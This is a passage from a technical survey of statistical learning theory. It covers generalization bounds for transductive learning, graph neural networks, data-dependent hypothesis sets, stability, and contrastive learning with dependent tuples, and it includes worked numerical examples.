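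The complexity term can still be large if the features allow the head to produce too many different outputs. El-Yaniv and Pechyony write the scores as $U\alpha$, where the matrix $U$ depends only on the inputs and the vector $\alpha$ may use the labels. If $U$ is the identity matrix, the algorithm can output any scores, and the bound is always vacuous. Thorsten Joachims's spectral graph transducer is a more useful case. It links similar inputs in a graph and uses the $r$ patterns that vary most smoothly over the graph as features. Its complexity is at most $\sqrt{2r(1/n+1/u)}$. Joachims needed $r=40$ for a nearly optimal test error. This limits the complexity to 0.126 with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, but only to 0.89 with 100 labelled examples and a very large unlabelled set.

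The guarantee covers only the unlabelled reviews the makers already have, and it holds only if annotators picked the labelled ones at random. It also fails if labels influence the representation, because a different split would then produce different features.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each layer replaces a node's features with a combination of its own features and those of its neighbours, so the features of a labelled node depend on unlabelled nodes too. If $X$ is the matrix of input features for all $N$ nodes, a layer computes

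$$H_k = \phi(b_k + S H_{k-1} W_k), \qquad H_0 = X,$$

where $W_k$ and $b_k$ are trainable, $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, and the fixed matrix $S$ says which nodes exchange features and with what weights.

*Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2021) begins with a generalization bound based on the VC dimension. For networks with ReLU units, the VC dimension is at most the smaller of the rank of $S$ and the width of the last hidden layer. With 100 labelled nodes and 95% confidence, the resulting bound exceeds 1 whenever both numbers are at least 2, so it is of little use. It also hardly distinguishes between choices of $S$, because their ranks are often similar.

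Their bound on the transductive Rademacher complexity does distinguish between them. For $K$ layers, with limits on the size of the weights and biases, it is

$$\frac{c_1N^2}{n(N-n)}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}c_2^k\|S\|_\infty^k + c_3c_2^K\|S\|_\infty^K\,\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the limits and on $\phi$. The norm $\|S\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $S$. The matrix $SX$ contains the features after one round of averaging over neighbours, and $\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}$ is the length of its longest column.

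Normalization helps by reducing the row sums of $S$. If each node adds up its own and its neighbours' features, $\|S\|_\infty$ is one more than the largest number of neighbours. In a graph where nodes have between 3 and 99 neighbours, that is 100, and two layers contribute a factor of 10,000. The usual normalization divides each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees (counting each node as its own neighbour), which lowers $\|S\|_\infty$ to at most 5 and the factor to at most 25.

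The term $\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}$ depends on how well the graph matches the features. To study this dependence, Esser and colleagues generated graphs with two communities and features with two clusters, and varied how closely the communities and clusters coincided. Both the bound and the measured error rose as the match improved. They found this counterintuitive and suggested that a poorer match may prevent overfitting. On Cora, a citation network, they varied the match indirectly by adding noise to the features and saw similar behaviour.

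The evidence supports the direction of these effects but not their size. The generated graphs had 500 nodes, 100 of them labelled, so the terms that do not depend on the network already add up to almost 0.8. The network's own term is also large, because $N^2/(n(N-n))$ is at least 4 however many nodes have labels. Esser and colleagues therefore plotted only the trend of the bound. Even that trend partly failed to match the effect of depth. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the measured error rose sharply over the first three layers and then more slowly. The bound correctly predicted that connections from the input features to later layers reduce the error.

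Later work keeps the transductive setting and refines the complexity term. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) breaks down the interaction between graph and features by frequency (how quickly a pattern varies across the graph) and supports Esser and colleagues' conclusion that this interaction matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity to the edge pattern and to how nodes combine their neighbours' features. *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies the random-split argument to the gradients of the loss instead of the loss.

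*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that when the task is to classify whole graphs, such as molecules, the graphs are generally i.i.d., so ordinary bounds apply. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a complexity of order $dLb/\sqrt n$ for $n$ graphs and $L$ layers, with $d$ features and at most $b$ neighbours per node.

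### Pooling the sample with a ghost sample

Most representations use labels, and most classifiers have to work on future data. Let $\mathcal H_S$ be the set of predictors that remain available once the sample $S$ has fixed the representation. The union of $\mathcal H_S$ over all possible samples is a fixed class, but it may be very large.

A prototype classifier might keep five training reviews and give each new review the label of the nearest one. For a given sample $S$, $\mathcal H_S$ contains one such classifier for each choice of five reviews from $S$. The union over all samples allows prototypes anywhere in the feature space. Two prototypes with opposite labels divide the space with a hyperplane, and if the reviews have 10,000 or more features, hyperplanes can generally produce any labelling of 10,000 reviews, so the union contains classifiers that fit random labels perfectly.

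Foster and colleagues take the union over far fewer samples. They pool $S$ with a ghost sample $T$, which may have a different size but here also has $n$ examples. The ghost examples are new data for a predictor chosen using $S$, so if its risk exceeds its empirical risk by $\varepsilon$, its average loss on $T$ will probably exceed its average loss on $S$ by at least $\varepsilon/2$, even when the hypothesis set depends on $S$. Once the pool $U$ of $2n$ examples is fixed, the training sample is a random half of it, and the union $\mathcal H_U$ of the hypothesis sets over all halves of $U$ does not depend on which half was drawn. This is the transductive setting again, with the choice of training examples in place of the choice of labels.

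For signs $\sigma_i = \pm1$ with equal probability, let

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_U = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_U}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)\Big].$$

The theorem of Foster and colleagues says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal H_S$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\max_U\hat{\mathfrak R}_U+3\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+4\sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

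In the prototype example, a pool of 20,000 reviews contains about $2.7\times10^{19}$ sets of five. The finite-class lemma bounds the complexity by 0.067, and the full margin is $0.134+0.081+0.057\approx0.27$, which is no longer vacuous but still loose. A more direct approach is to treat the 9,995 reviews that are not prototypes as test data and take a union bound over the choices of five, which gives a margin of 0.047.

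Pooling does not help the feature selector with 100 examples and 10,000 random bits. The selector can choose almost any bit on some half of a pool of 200 examples, because some half contains most of the examples on which that bit agrees with the labels. The union over halves therefore includes nearly all 10,000 bits, and the margin from the theorem is about 2.

### Letting the set change with the sample

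Pooling does not use the fact that similar samples usually give similar hypothesis sets. Foster and colleagues call a family of sets $\beta$-stable if, for any two samples that differ in one example, every predictor in one set has a counterpart in the other whose loss differs from its own by at most $\beta$ on every possible example. This property gives rise to the factor $1+2\beta n$ on the confidence term. The factor contains $2\beta$ because the counterpart's risk and empirical risk may each differ by $\beta$ from those of the original predictor.

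The average of the largest gap needs a new complexity measure. In the standard proof, exchanging a training example with its ghost must leave the class unchanged. Foster and colleagues instead let the class change along with the exchange. Draw two samples, $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ and $T=(z'_1,\dots,z'_n)$, and random signs. Build a mixed sample that contains $z_i$ where $\sigma_i=+1$ and $z'_i$ where $\sigma_i=-1$, and let $\mathcal H^\sigma_{S,T}$ be the hypothesis set that this mixed sample produces. The Rademacher complexity of the sample-dependent sets is

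$$\mathfrak R^\diamond_n=\mathbb E_{S,T,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H^\sigma_{S,T}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z'_i)\Big].$$

Each example of $T$ now has a minus sign if it was used in training and a plus sign if it was not. The sum is therefore large when predictors do well on the examples used to form their set and badly on the others.

For the feature selector, the selected bit has an average loss of 0.31 on the examples used to select it and 0.5 on the rest, so $\mathfrak R^\diamond_n$ is about $\frac12(0.5-0.31)=0.095$. Twice this is 0.19, which equals the average gap. The new measure therefore accounts for the selection that the ordinary complexity misses, and if the full bound fails, the stability factor must be the cause.

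The main theorem of Foster and colleagues takes the smallest of three margins. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap of every $h$ in $\mathcal H_S$ is at most each of the following:

| Name used here | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rademacher margin | $\min(2\mathfrak R^\diamond_n,\bar\chi)+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ |
| Cross-validation margin | $\sqrt e\,\chi+4\sqrt{(1/n+2\beta)\ln(6/\delta)}$ |
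| Diameter margin | $48(3\beta+\Delta_{\max})\ln n\,\ln(5n^3/\delta)+\sqrt{(4/n)\ln(4/\delta)}$ |

Replacing one training example can change the hypothesis set, and $\chi$ measures the effect on the loss at the removed example. For each training example, we find the largest amount by which the loss of a predictor from the new set can exceed the loss of a predictor from the old set on that example. Averaging this amount over the training examples and taking the worst sample gives $\chi$, while averaging over samples instead gives $\bar\chi$. The diameter $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference in loss between two predictors of the same set on a training example.

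When the hypothesis class is fixed in advance, $\beta$ is 0 and the Rademacher margin reduces to the standard one. When each sample's hypothesis set contains a single predictor, $\Delta_{\max}$ is 0 and $\chi$ is at most $\beta$, so the other two margins reduce to known bounds for stable algorithms.

### How small the change has to be

When $\beta=1/n$, as in mean subtraction, the stability factor is 3 for every $n$, and the Rademacher margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if $\mathfrak R^\diamond_n$ does.

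With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the confidence term is about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ for large $n$. At 95% confidence this is 2.45, so the Rademacher margin stays vacuous however large the sample is. The cross-validation margin still shrinks as $n$ grows, but its second term, about $12.4\,n^{-1/4}$, falls below 1 only beyond about 24,000 examples and reaches 0.1 at about 235 million. The cross-validation margin is also useful only if $\chi$ is small, which rules out a rich family of heads, because two heads that disagree on many training examples make $\chi$ large.

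For a single predictor with $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the diameter margin shrinks faster than the cross-validation margin, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ times two logarithmic factors. But its constants are so large that it becomes the smaller of the two only beyond about $10^{19}$ examples.

### Stable representations

Foster and colleagues apply the theorem to a representation $\varphi_S$ followed by any head from a fixed class. They make three assumptions.

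- Replacing one training example moves the feature vector of every input by at most $s$, where $s$ is of order $1/n$.
- Every head is $L_g$-Lipschitz.
- The loss is $L_\ell$-Lipschitz in the score.

The counterpart of the predictor $g(\varphi_S(x))$ is then $g(\varphi_{S'}(x))$, with the same head on the new features. The scores differ by at most $L_gs$ and the losses by at most $L_\ell L_gs$, so $\beta=L_\ell L_gs$, and the gap is at most

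$$2\mathfrak R^\diamond_n+(1+2L_\ell L_g s n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second stage of training need not be stable, because the bound covers every head. Small classification margins loosen the bound, however. With $s=1/n$, $L_g=1$ and 10,000 examples, a ramp loss with $\gamma=1$ gives a confidence term of 0.037. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.1 multiplies the stability parameter by ten and raises the confidence term to 0.26.

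Stability also limits the complexity term, as a short calculation shows for linear heads of norm 1, features of length at most 1, labels $y=\pm1$ and the loss $(1-yf(x))/2$. With fixed features, products of different signs average to zero. Here the features depend on the signs, but flipping one sign moves each feature vector by at most $s$, so each product of signs and features averages at most $s$ in size. Writing $s=c/n$, the sum over all pairs is at most $cn$, and

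$$\mathfrak R^\diamond_n\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+c}n}.$$

For $c=1$ and 10,000 examples, the full margin of the stability bound is $0.014+0.024\approx0.039$. Splitting the sample in half gives 0.031, and a representation fixed in advance gives 0.022. The stability bound has a smaller margin than splitting only when $c$ is below about 0.55, although splitting leaves only half the data for learning the representation.

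The paper's worked example is principal components regression, which projects the inputs onto the $k$ directions in which the sample varies most and then fits a linear predictor. Foster and colleagues assume that inputs have length at most $r$ and that the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix differ by at least $\lambda$. With enough data, the sample covariance matrix has a similar gap with high probability. Replacing one input then changes the top $k$ directions only slightly, so the features move by at most a constant times $r^3/(\lambda n)$. Without a gap, replacing one input could change the $k$-th direction to a very different one.

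For weight vectors of norm at most $B$, the theorem gives a margin of order $L_\ell B(r^3/\lambda)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. This example does not need stability, though, because a linear predictor of norm $B$ on projected inputs is also a linear predictor of norm at most $B$ on the raw inputs. Every $\mathcal H_S$ therefore lies inside one fixed class, and the ordinary bound applies with no condition on the eigenvalues. The stability bound can be much worse because it grows with $1/\lambda$, and the eigenvalue gap $\lambda$ is at most 0.01 when $r=1$ and $k=100$.

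Bagging is a better example of the theorem's usefulness. Many models are each trained on a random subset of $p$ examples, and their outputs become features for a weighted average. Replacing one example affects only about a fraction $p/n$ of the models, so the average is stable even if the individual models are not, provided that no weight is too large. A fixed class would have to contain every model that any $p$ examples could produce, whereas the complexity in the bound of Foster and colleagues is only of order $\sqrt{p\ln(n)/n}$. With a million examples, $p=50$, predictions between 0 and 1, a 1-Lipschitz loss, a very large number of models and weights of up to twice their average, the margin is about 0.35 at 90% confidence. The margin tends to zero when $p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ and the number of models grows faster than $p$.

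### Why feature selection is not stable

On the coin-flip data, the feature selector has $\beta=1$, because replacing one example can make it switch to a feature that is wrong on some inputs where the old one was right. With 100 examples, the cross-validation margin exceeds 12, and the other two margins are larger.

Foster and colleagues also extend the theorem to sets that are stable only with high probability over the sample. That does not help here, because on most samples one replacement can change which feature is selected. It does help when one feature is clearly best. Suppose one of the 10,000 bits agrees with the label 75% of the time, and there are 10,000 examples. That bit agrees with the label on about 7,500 examples and the best random bit on about 5,200, so no single replacement can change the selection, except on samples of negligible probability. The margin is then essentially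 0.012, the same as for a predictor fixed in advance, whereas the union bound over all the bits gives 0.025. The selected feature's lead matters for the same reason as the eigenvalue gap in principal components regression.

### Measuring stability in trained networks

For a neural network, neither $\beta$ nor $\mathfrak R^\diamond_n$ is easy to find. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* points out that computing the complexity would require a training run for every mixture of $S$ and $T$, and there are $2^n$ of them. The paper proves a bound that needs only the set $\mathcal H_S$ from the actual run. It holds for any $J$ that divides $n$:

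$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_S}\big(R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\big)\Big]\le2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_{J}(\mathcal H_S)\big]+2J\beta.$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak R}_J(\mathcal H_S)$ is the ordinary empirical Rademacher complexity on $J$ new examples, independent of the training run. A larger $J$ reduces the complexity and increases the stability term. For a fixed class, $\beta=0$ and setting $J=n$ recovers the standard bound, while $J=1$ for a single predictor gives a bound of $2\beta$. The best choice of $J$ usually gives a bound of order $\beta^{1/3}$, or $n^{-1/3}$ when $\beta$ is of order $1/n$. This rate is slower than the $1/\sqrt n$ of Foster and colleagues, and the guarantee holds only on average over samples. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024) uses PAC-Bayes theory instead of stability, comparing the learned set with a prior distribution over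 sets.

To test the stability bound, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues fine-tuned two networks for 500 steps and took $\mathcal H_S$ to be every version of the network during those steps. They estimated $\beta$ by replacing 50 training examples, retraining, and comparing losses on 500 held-out examples. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), the largest measured gap was between 6% and 13%, depending on the training settings, and the bound was between 68% and 105%. For a graph neural network, the gaps were about 5% and the bounds between 48% and 76%. Settings with a smaller $\beta$ tended to have smaller gaps. The definition of $\beta$ covers every possible example, so an estimate from 500 of them is probably too low, which would make the true bounds higher than these figures.

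## Training on pairs and tuples that share data points

The bounds so far apply to an average loss in which each example appears once. When a model learns from pairs of reviews, as in the earlier example, different terms of the average can share a review and so depend on one another, even if the class of predictors is fixed in advance.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a representation $\varphi$ to give similar features to items of the same class and different features to items of different classes. A training tuple contains $k+2$ items: an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ from the anchor's class, and $k$ negatives $x^-_1,\dots,x^-_k$ from other classes. For each negative, let

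$$v_i=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x^+)\rangle-\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x^-_i)\rangle$$

be the amount by which the anchor resembles the positive more than that negative. The logistic contrastive loss of the tuple is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-v_i}\Big),$$

which is small when the anchor is much closer to the positive than to any negative. If all feature vectors have length 1, each $v_i$ lies between −2 and 2, so the loss is at most $\ln(1+ke^2)$. That is 4.3 for $k=10$ and 6.2 for $k=64$, and dividing by it brings the losses back to between 0 and 1.

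The contrastive risk is the expected loss on a new tuple. Arora and colleagues showed in 2019 that a version of it bounds the error of a simple classifier that compares an item's features with the average features of each class. They assumed independent tuples, and their generalization bound grew with the number of negatives, $k$. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a bound of this kind requires more than four billion tuples per learned feature for a system that used 65,536 negatives. Lei and colleagues removed the dependence on $k$, up to logarithms. The logistic loss changes by no more than the largest change in any one $v_i$, so they could cover the class on the $nk$ triplets of anchor, positive and single negative. Covering numbers depend on the number of triplets only through its logarithm.

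Independent tuples use up data quickly. Suppose an image classifier is trained on 50,000 labelled images in ten equally common classes. With 64 negatives, a tuple takes 66 images, so the pool yields only 757 tuples that share no image. In practice, engineers reuse images across tuples. With ten negatives, this allows about $2\times10^{48}$ different valid tuples, and training uses a random selection of them.

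This problem does not arise for methods that only train a model to give two distorted copies of the same image similar features. Each image then contributes to one term, so the ordinary bounds apply.

### Averaging over disjoint blocks

Four reviews form six pairs, and there are three ways to split the reviews into two disjoint pairs: 12 and 34, 13 and 24, or 14 and 23. Each pair appears in exactly one split, so the average loss over all six pairs is the average of three means, each over two independent pairs.

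The same rearrangement works for tuples of any size $s$ from $n$ i.i.d. points. Shuffle the points, cut them into $q=\lfloor n/s\rfloor$ disjoint blocks, and let $V_\pi(h)$ be the average loss of predictor $h$ on the blocks that the shuffle $\pi$ produces. Then the average loss over all tuples is

$$U(h)=\frac1{n!}\sum_\pi V_\pi(h).$$

An average over all tuples from a sample is called a U-statistic, a term Hoeffding introduced in 1948. The same average results from shuffling the sample in every possible order, cutting each shuffle into $q$ disjoint blocks the size of a tuple, and averaging over all the blocks. Different shuffles reuse the same data points, but if those points are independent, the $q$ blocks within any one shuffle are independent too.

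The largest gap of an average is at most the average of the largest gaps, so

$$\sup_h\big(R(h)-U(h)\big)\le\frac1{n!}\sum_\pi\sup_h\big(R(h)-V_\pi(h)\big).$$

Each term on the right has the same distribution as the largest gap on $q$ independent tuples, so its mean is at most $2\mathfrak R_q(\mathcal F)$ by the standard ghost-sample argument.

A bound that holds with high probability takes one more step, because a union bound over $n!$ shuffles would be useless. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality works by bounding the expected exponential of the largest gap, and whatever it proves for one shuffle therefore carries over to the average of all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

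$$R(h)\le U(h)+2\,\mathfrak R_q(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2q}}.$$

For pairs from 10,000 reviews, $q$ is 5,000 and the last term is 0.017, compared with 0.024 from applying McDiarmid's inequality directly to the reviews. The bound is the same as for a single set of 5,000 disjoint pairs, so it shows that reusing reviews across pairs does no harm, but not that it helps.

### One average for each class

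Contrastive tuples do not fit this scheme directly, because a random set of $k+2$ images is usually not a valid tuple. The anchor and positive have to share a class and the negatives have to come from outside it. Nong and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, therefore build a separate average for each class. For class $c$, with $N_c$ of the $N$ images, they shuffle the images of the class and cut them into pairs, and shuffle all other images and cut them into groups of $k$. They then match pairs with groups until one kind runs out, which gives

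$$B_c=\min\Big(\Big\lfloor\frac{N_c}2\Big\rfloor,\Big\lfloor\frac{N-N_c}k\Big\rfloor\Big)$$

disjoint tuples. Averaging over all shuffles gives the average loss over every valid tuple with an anchor in class $c$, and the full estimate weights each class by its share $N_c/N$ of the pool.

Their first theorem concerns the representation with the lowest value of this estimate. Let $\rho_c$ be the probability of class $c$, let $C$ be the number of classes, and suppose that the Rademacher complexity of the loss class on the disjoint tuples of class $c$ is at most $K_c/\sqrt{B_c}$. (Dudley's integral supplies a value for $K_c$.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the chosen representation exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most a constant times

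$$\frac{\sum_c\rho_cK_c+\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)}}{\sqrt{\tilde N}},\qquad \tilde N=N\min\Big(\frac{\min_c\rho_c}2,\frac{1-\max_c\rho_c}k\Big).$$

$\tilde N$ is the effective sample size. For 50,000 images in ten balanced classes and $k=10$, the two candidates for the minimum are 0.05 and 0.09, so $\tilde N$ is 2,500. For $k=64$, the second candidate falls to 0.014 and $\tilde N$ is about 703. Up to 18 negatives, the supply of anchor pairs limits $\tilde N$, so adding negatives loosens the bound only through $K_c$ and the range of the loss. Beyond 18, the supply of negatives limits $\tilde N$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/k$.

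The 703 is close to the 757 disjoint tuples in the pool. But for $k=10$, the pool contains 4,166 disjoint tuples, considerably more than 2,500. The theorem is loose here because it bounds the error for each class separately and then adds the ten errors, as if all could be large in the same direction at once.

The constants are also large. Nong and Ledent's confidence term for one class includes a factor of 8. For losses between 0 and 1, at 95% confidence over all ten classes, the term is 0.28 with 2,500 tuples per class and 0.52 with 703. Applying McDiarmid's argument to the blocks, as above, removes the factor of 8 and reduces these values to 0.035 and 0.065.

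In practice, training uses a sample of the $10^{48}$ tuples, and the second theorem covers training on $M$ random ones. Each draw picks a class with probability $N_c/N$, then an anchor and a positive from that class, then $k$ negatives from the other classes. The $M$ tuples share images, but once the pool is fixed they are independent draws from it. The ordinary Rademacher bound therefore limits the difference between the average over the $M$ tuples and the average over all of them, and the first theorem limits the difference between that full average and the risk. Sampling adds a term of order $1/\sqrt M$ to the bound. With a million tuples, the confidence part of this term is about 0.001, so the number of images determines the bound.

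To test whether recycling helps, Nong and Ledent trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained some networks on only $n$ disjoint tuples and others on $M$ tuples drawn from the same images, using $n=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ with five random initializations each. To measure classification, they trained a linear classifier on the learned features. For both values of $n$, the networks with recycled tuples did better on the contrastive loss and on classification. With $n=100$, they soon came close to networks trained on every valid tuple. The theorem is compatible with this result but does not predict it, because its bound for recycled tuples is no smaller than its bound for disjoint ones.

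A second experiment tested the effective sample size more directly. The data came from Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions, one per class, and a binary search found the number of points needed for a generalization gap of 0.5. This number grew linearly with the number of classes (5 to 50, with three negatives) and with the number of negatives (5 to 50, with five classes). The theorem predicts growth proportional to $2C$ in the first series. In the second, it predicts a constant up to $k=8$ and growth proportional to $k$ after that, so only the first of the ten settings lies in the flat part.

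### Rare classes

The effective sample size depends on the rarest class, so it is often a poor measure of how much data there is. Suppose nine of ten classes have 11.1% of the images each and the tenth has 0.1%. With 50,000 images and ten negatives, $\tilde N$ drops from 2,500 for balanced classes to 25, although the tenth class hardly affects the risk.

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, remove this dependence by allowing larger errors for rarer classes. When anchor pairs are the limit, the error for class $c$ is of order $1/\sqrt{N\rho_c/2}$. The class has weight $\rho_c$ in the risk, so it contributes an error of order $\sqrt{2\rho_c/N}$, which vanishes as the class gets rarer. Adding up the contributions gives

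$$\sqrt{\frac2N}\,\sum_{c}\sqrt{\rho_c}\le\sqrt{\frac{2C}N},$$

with equality when the classes are balanced. In the example, the effective sample size rises from 25 to about 2,700. The general theorem gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\max(k,C)/N}$, up to a logarithm, for any class distribution in which no class has more than half the data, provided that $N$ is at least of order $k^2$.

This is still discouraging when there are very many classes. With 10,000 balanced classes, ten million images and 64 negatives, there are only 500 anchor pairs per class. Nong and Ledent therefore propose a second estimator that pools the classes. It first lets the negatives come from anywhere, including the anchor's own class, and then subtracts an estimate of the resulting bias. Let $\tau=1-\sum_c\rho_c(1-\rho_c)^k$ be the probability that at least one of $k$ unrestricted negatives shares the anchor's class.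 The estimator targets

$$\frac1{1-\tau}R_{\text{any}}(\varphi)-\frac\tau{1-\tau}R_{\text{same}}(\varphi),$$

where $R_{\text{any}}$ is the risk with unrestricted negatives and $R_{\text{same}}$ is the risk when one negative must come from the anchor's class and the others are unrestricted. If the classes outnumber the negatives, the bound is of order

$$\frac{K}{1-\tau}\sqrt{\frac kN}+\frac1{(1-\tau)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(C/\delta)}N}+\frac{Ck}{N(1-\tau)}.$$

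Here $K$ measures the complexity of the loss class, again through Dudley's integral. The number of classes no longer multiplies $K$, which matters most for large networks. In the example with 10,000 classes, $1-\tau$ is 0.994 and the effective sample size in the first term is about 156,000 instead of 500. The other two terms are 0.11 and 0.06, ignoring constants. But with ten balanced classes and 64 negatives, almost every tuple contains a collision, so $1-\tau$ is 0.0012 and the bound is useless.

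The target is also not quite the contrastive risk, because forcing one collision and leaving the other negatives free does not reproduce the mixture of tuples that collide by chance. The paper notes this in an erratum and gives another estimator for the contrastive risk. The bound for that estimator keeps the rate $\sqrt{k/N}$ in the complexity term when no class has more than a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the data. In general, however, it contains the factor $(1-\max_c\rho_c)^{-k}$, which is 1,024 when one class has half the data and there are ten negatives.

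Nong and Ledent compared the class-wise and pooled estimators on image datasets in which one class had about half the examples and the others became exponentially rarer. They trained a small network with each estimator, put a linear classifier on top, and computed F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the five rarest classes.

| Dataset | Negatives | Class-wise estimator | Pooled estimator |
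|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 7 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 7 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The pooled estimator did better throughout, but the results are little evidence for or against the bound. Rare classes barely affect the contrastive risk, so a bound on that risk cannot explain large differences in how well a classifier recognizes them. CIFAR-100, with 100 balanced classes, is closer to the setting of the theory. On that dataset, a convolutional network trained with three negatives scored 0.33 with the pooled estimator, 0.27 with the class-wise one and 0.29 with SupCon, a standard contrastive method.

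### Colouring the dependency graph

Shuffling works because the average includes every tuple equally. Many training sets instead contain an irregular selection of pairs, and a more general tool, the dependency graph, handles these. The graph has one vertex for each of the $m$ terms in the average and an edge between any two terms that share a data point. Terms with no edges between them use disjoint data points, so they are independent. Colouring the vertices so that neighbours have different colours therefore splits the average into groups of independent terms, one per colour.

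Fractional colouring allows a term to belong to several groups. Each group $I_j$ of independent terms gets a nonnegative weight $w_j$, so that the weights of the groups containing any given term add up to 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional chromatic number $\chi$. Five pairs arranged in a ring (12, 23, 34, 45 and 51) need three colours, because a group of disjoint pairs has at most two members. But there are five groups of two disjoint pairs, and each pair belongs to two of them, so giving each group a weight of 1/2 makes the total 2.5.

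In 2005 Usunier, Amini and Gallinari used this splitting to define the fractional Rademacher complexity. With $t_i$ for the $i$-th pair or tuple and the normalization used for the ordinary complexity, it is

$$\mathfrak R^*_m(\mathcal F)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_jw_j\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i\in I_j}\sigma_if(t_i)\Big].$$

The supremum stands inside the sum over groups, so each group has its own worst function, and the ghost-sample argument applies to each group separately. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class then satisfies

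$$R(h)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell(h,t_i)+2\,\mathfrak R^*_m(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\chi\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The last term comes from Svante Janson's 2004 inequality for sums of partly dependent variables, which Usunier and colleagues extended to suprema.

Both terms lose the same factor. Suppose the supremum over a group of $g$ independent terms averages at most $K\sqrt g$, as it does for linear heads with $K=B\Lambda$. The fractional complexity is then at most $K/m$ times $\sum_jw_j\sqrt{|I_j|}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

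$$\sum_jw_j\sqrt{|I_j|}\le\sqrt{\sum_jw_j}\,\sqrt{\sum_jw_j|I_j|}=\sqrt{\chi m},$$

because the weights add up to $\chi$ and every term has total weight 1. The complexity is at most $K\sqrt{\chi/m}$, and the effective sample size is $m/\chi$. The same colouring also works with other kinds of bound, including a "chromatic" version of PAC-Bayes theory, and proofs for dependent sequences use a related grouping into blocks of time.

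### Ranking with both devices

Suppose a hospital trains a score to rank sick people above healthy ones, using data from 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people. The loss is the fraction of the 990,000 sick-healthy pairs that the score orders wrongly, which equals one minus the AUC.

The pairs can be coloured by arranging them in a table with 100 rows for the sick people and 9,900 columns for the healthy ones. Two pairs share a person exactly when they lie in the same row or column. The table's diagonals, wrapping from the last column to the first, therefore split the pairs into 9,900 groups of 100 disjoint pairs, and each group gets one colour. No fractional colouring has a smaller total weight, because the 9,900 pairs that contain a given sick person all share that person, so no two of them can be in the same group. The effective sample size is 990,000/9,900, or 100. Shuffling the sick and healthy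 people and pairing them one to one also gives 100 disjoint pairs. With either method, the confidence term is 0.12, and recruiting more healthy people does not reduce it.

The agreement arises because the sets of blocks produced by all possible shuffles, weighted equally, form a fractional colouring. When the average is over all tuples, each shuffle yields $q$ disjoint tuples, so the total weight is $m/q$ and the effective sample size is at least $q$. For all pairs of 10,000 reviews, a colouring is equivalent to a round-robin tournament schedule with 9,999 rounds of 5,000 matches, so the effective sample size is again 5,000.

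The two devices give different bounds when training uses only some of the pairs. If the makers compare each review with exactly three others, they have 15,000 pairs. Vizing's theorem guarantees that four colours are enough, so the effective sample size is at least 3,750 and the confidence term at most 0.020, provided the choice of pairs does not depend on the reviews' content. If the makers instead draw 15,000 pairs at random, some reviews will appear in ten or more pairs. The graph then needs at least ten colours, and its confidence term is at least 0.032. The two-step argument for random tuples gives $0.019+0.011=0.030$, which does not depend on how many pairs any one review appears in.

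A dependency graph records whether two terms share a point but not how strongly that point affects them, and shuffling does not account for this strength either. Suppose a predictor always answers that two reviews agree, so its loss on a pair is 1 if the opinions differ and 0 otherwise. If half of all reviews are positive, two pairs that share a review have independent losses, because any review disagrees with half of all others. The average loss over all pairs of 10,000 reviews then has a standard deviation of only 0.00007. If 90% of reviews are positive, the standard deviation is 0.0048, because a negative review disagrees with most others and raises the loss on thousands of pairs. The confidence term is 0.017 in both cases.

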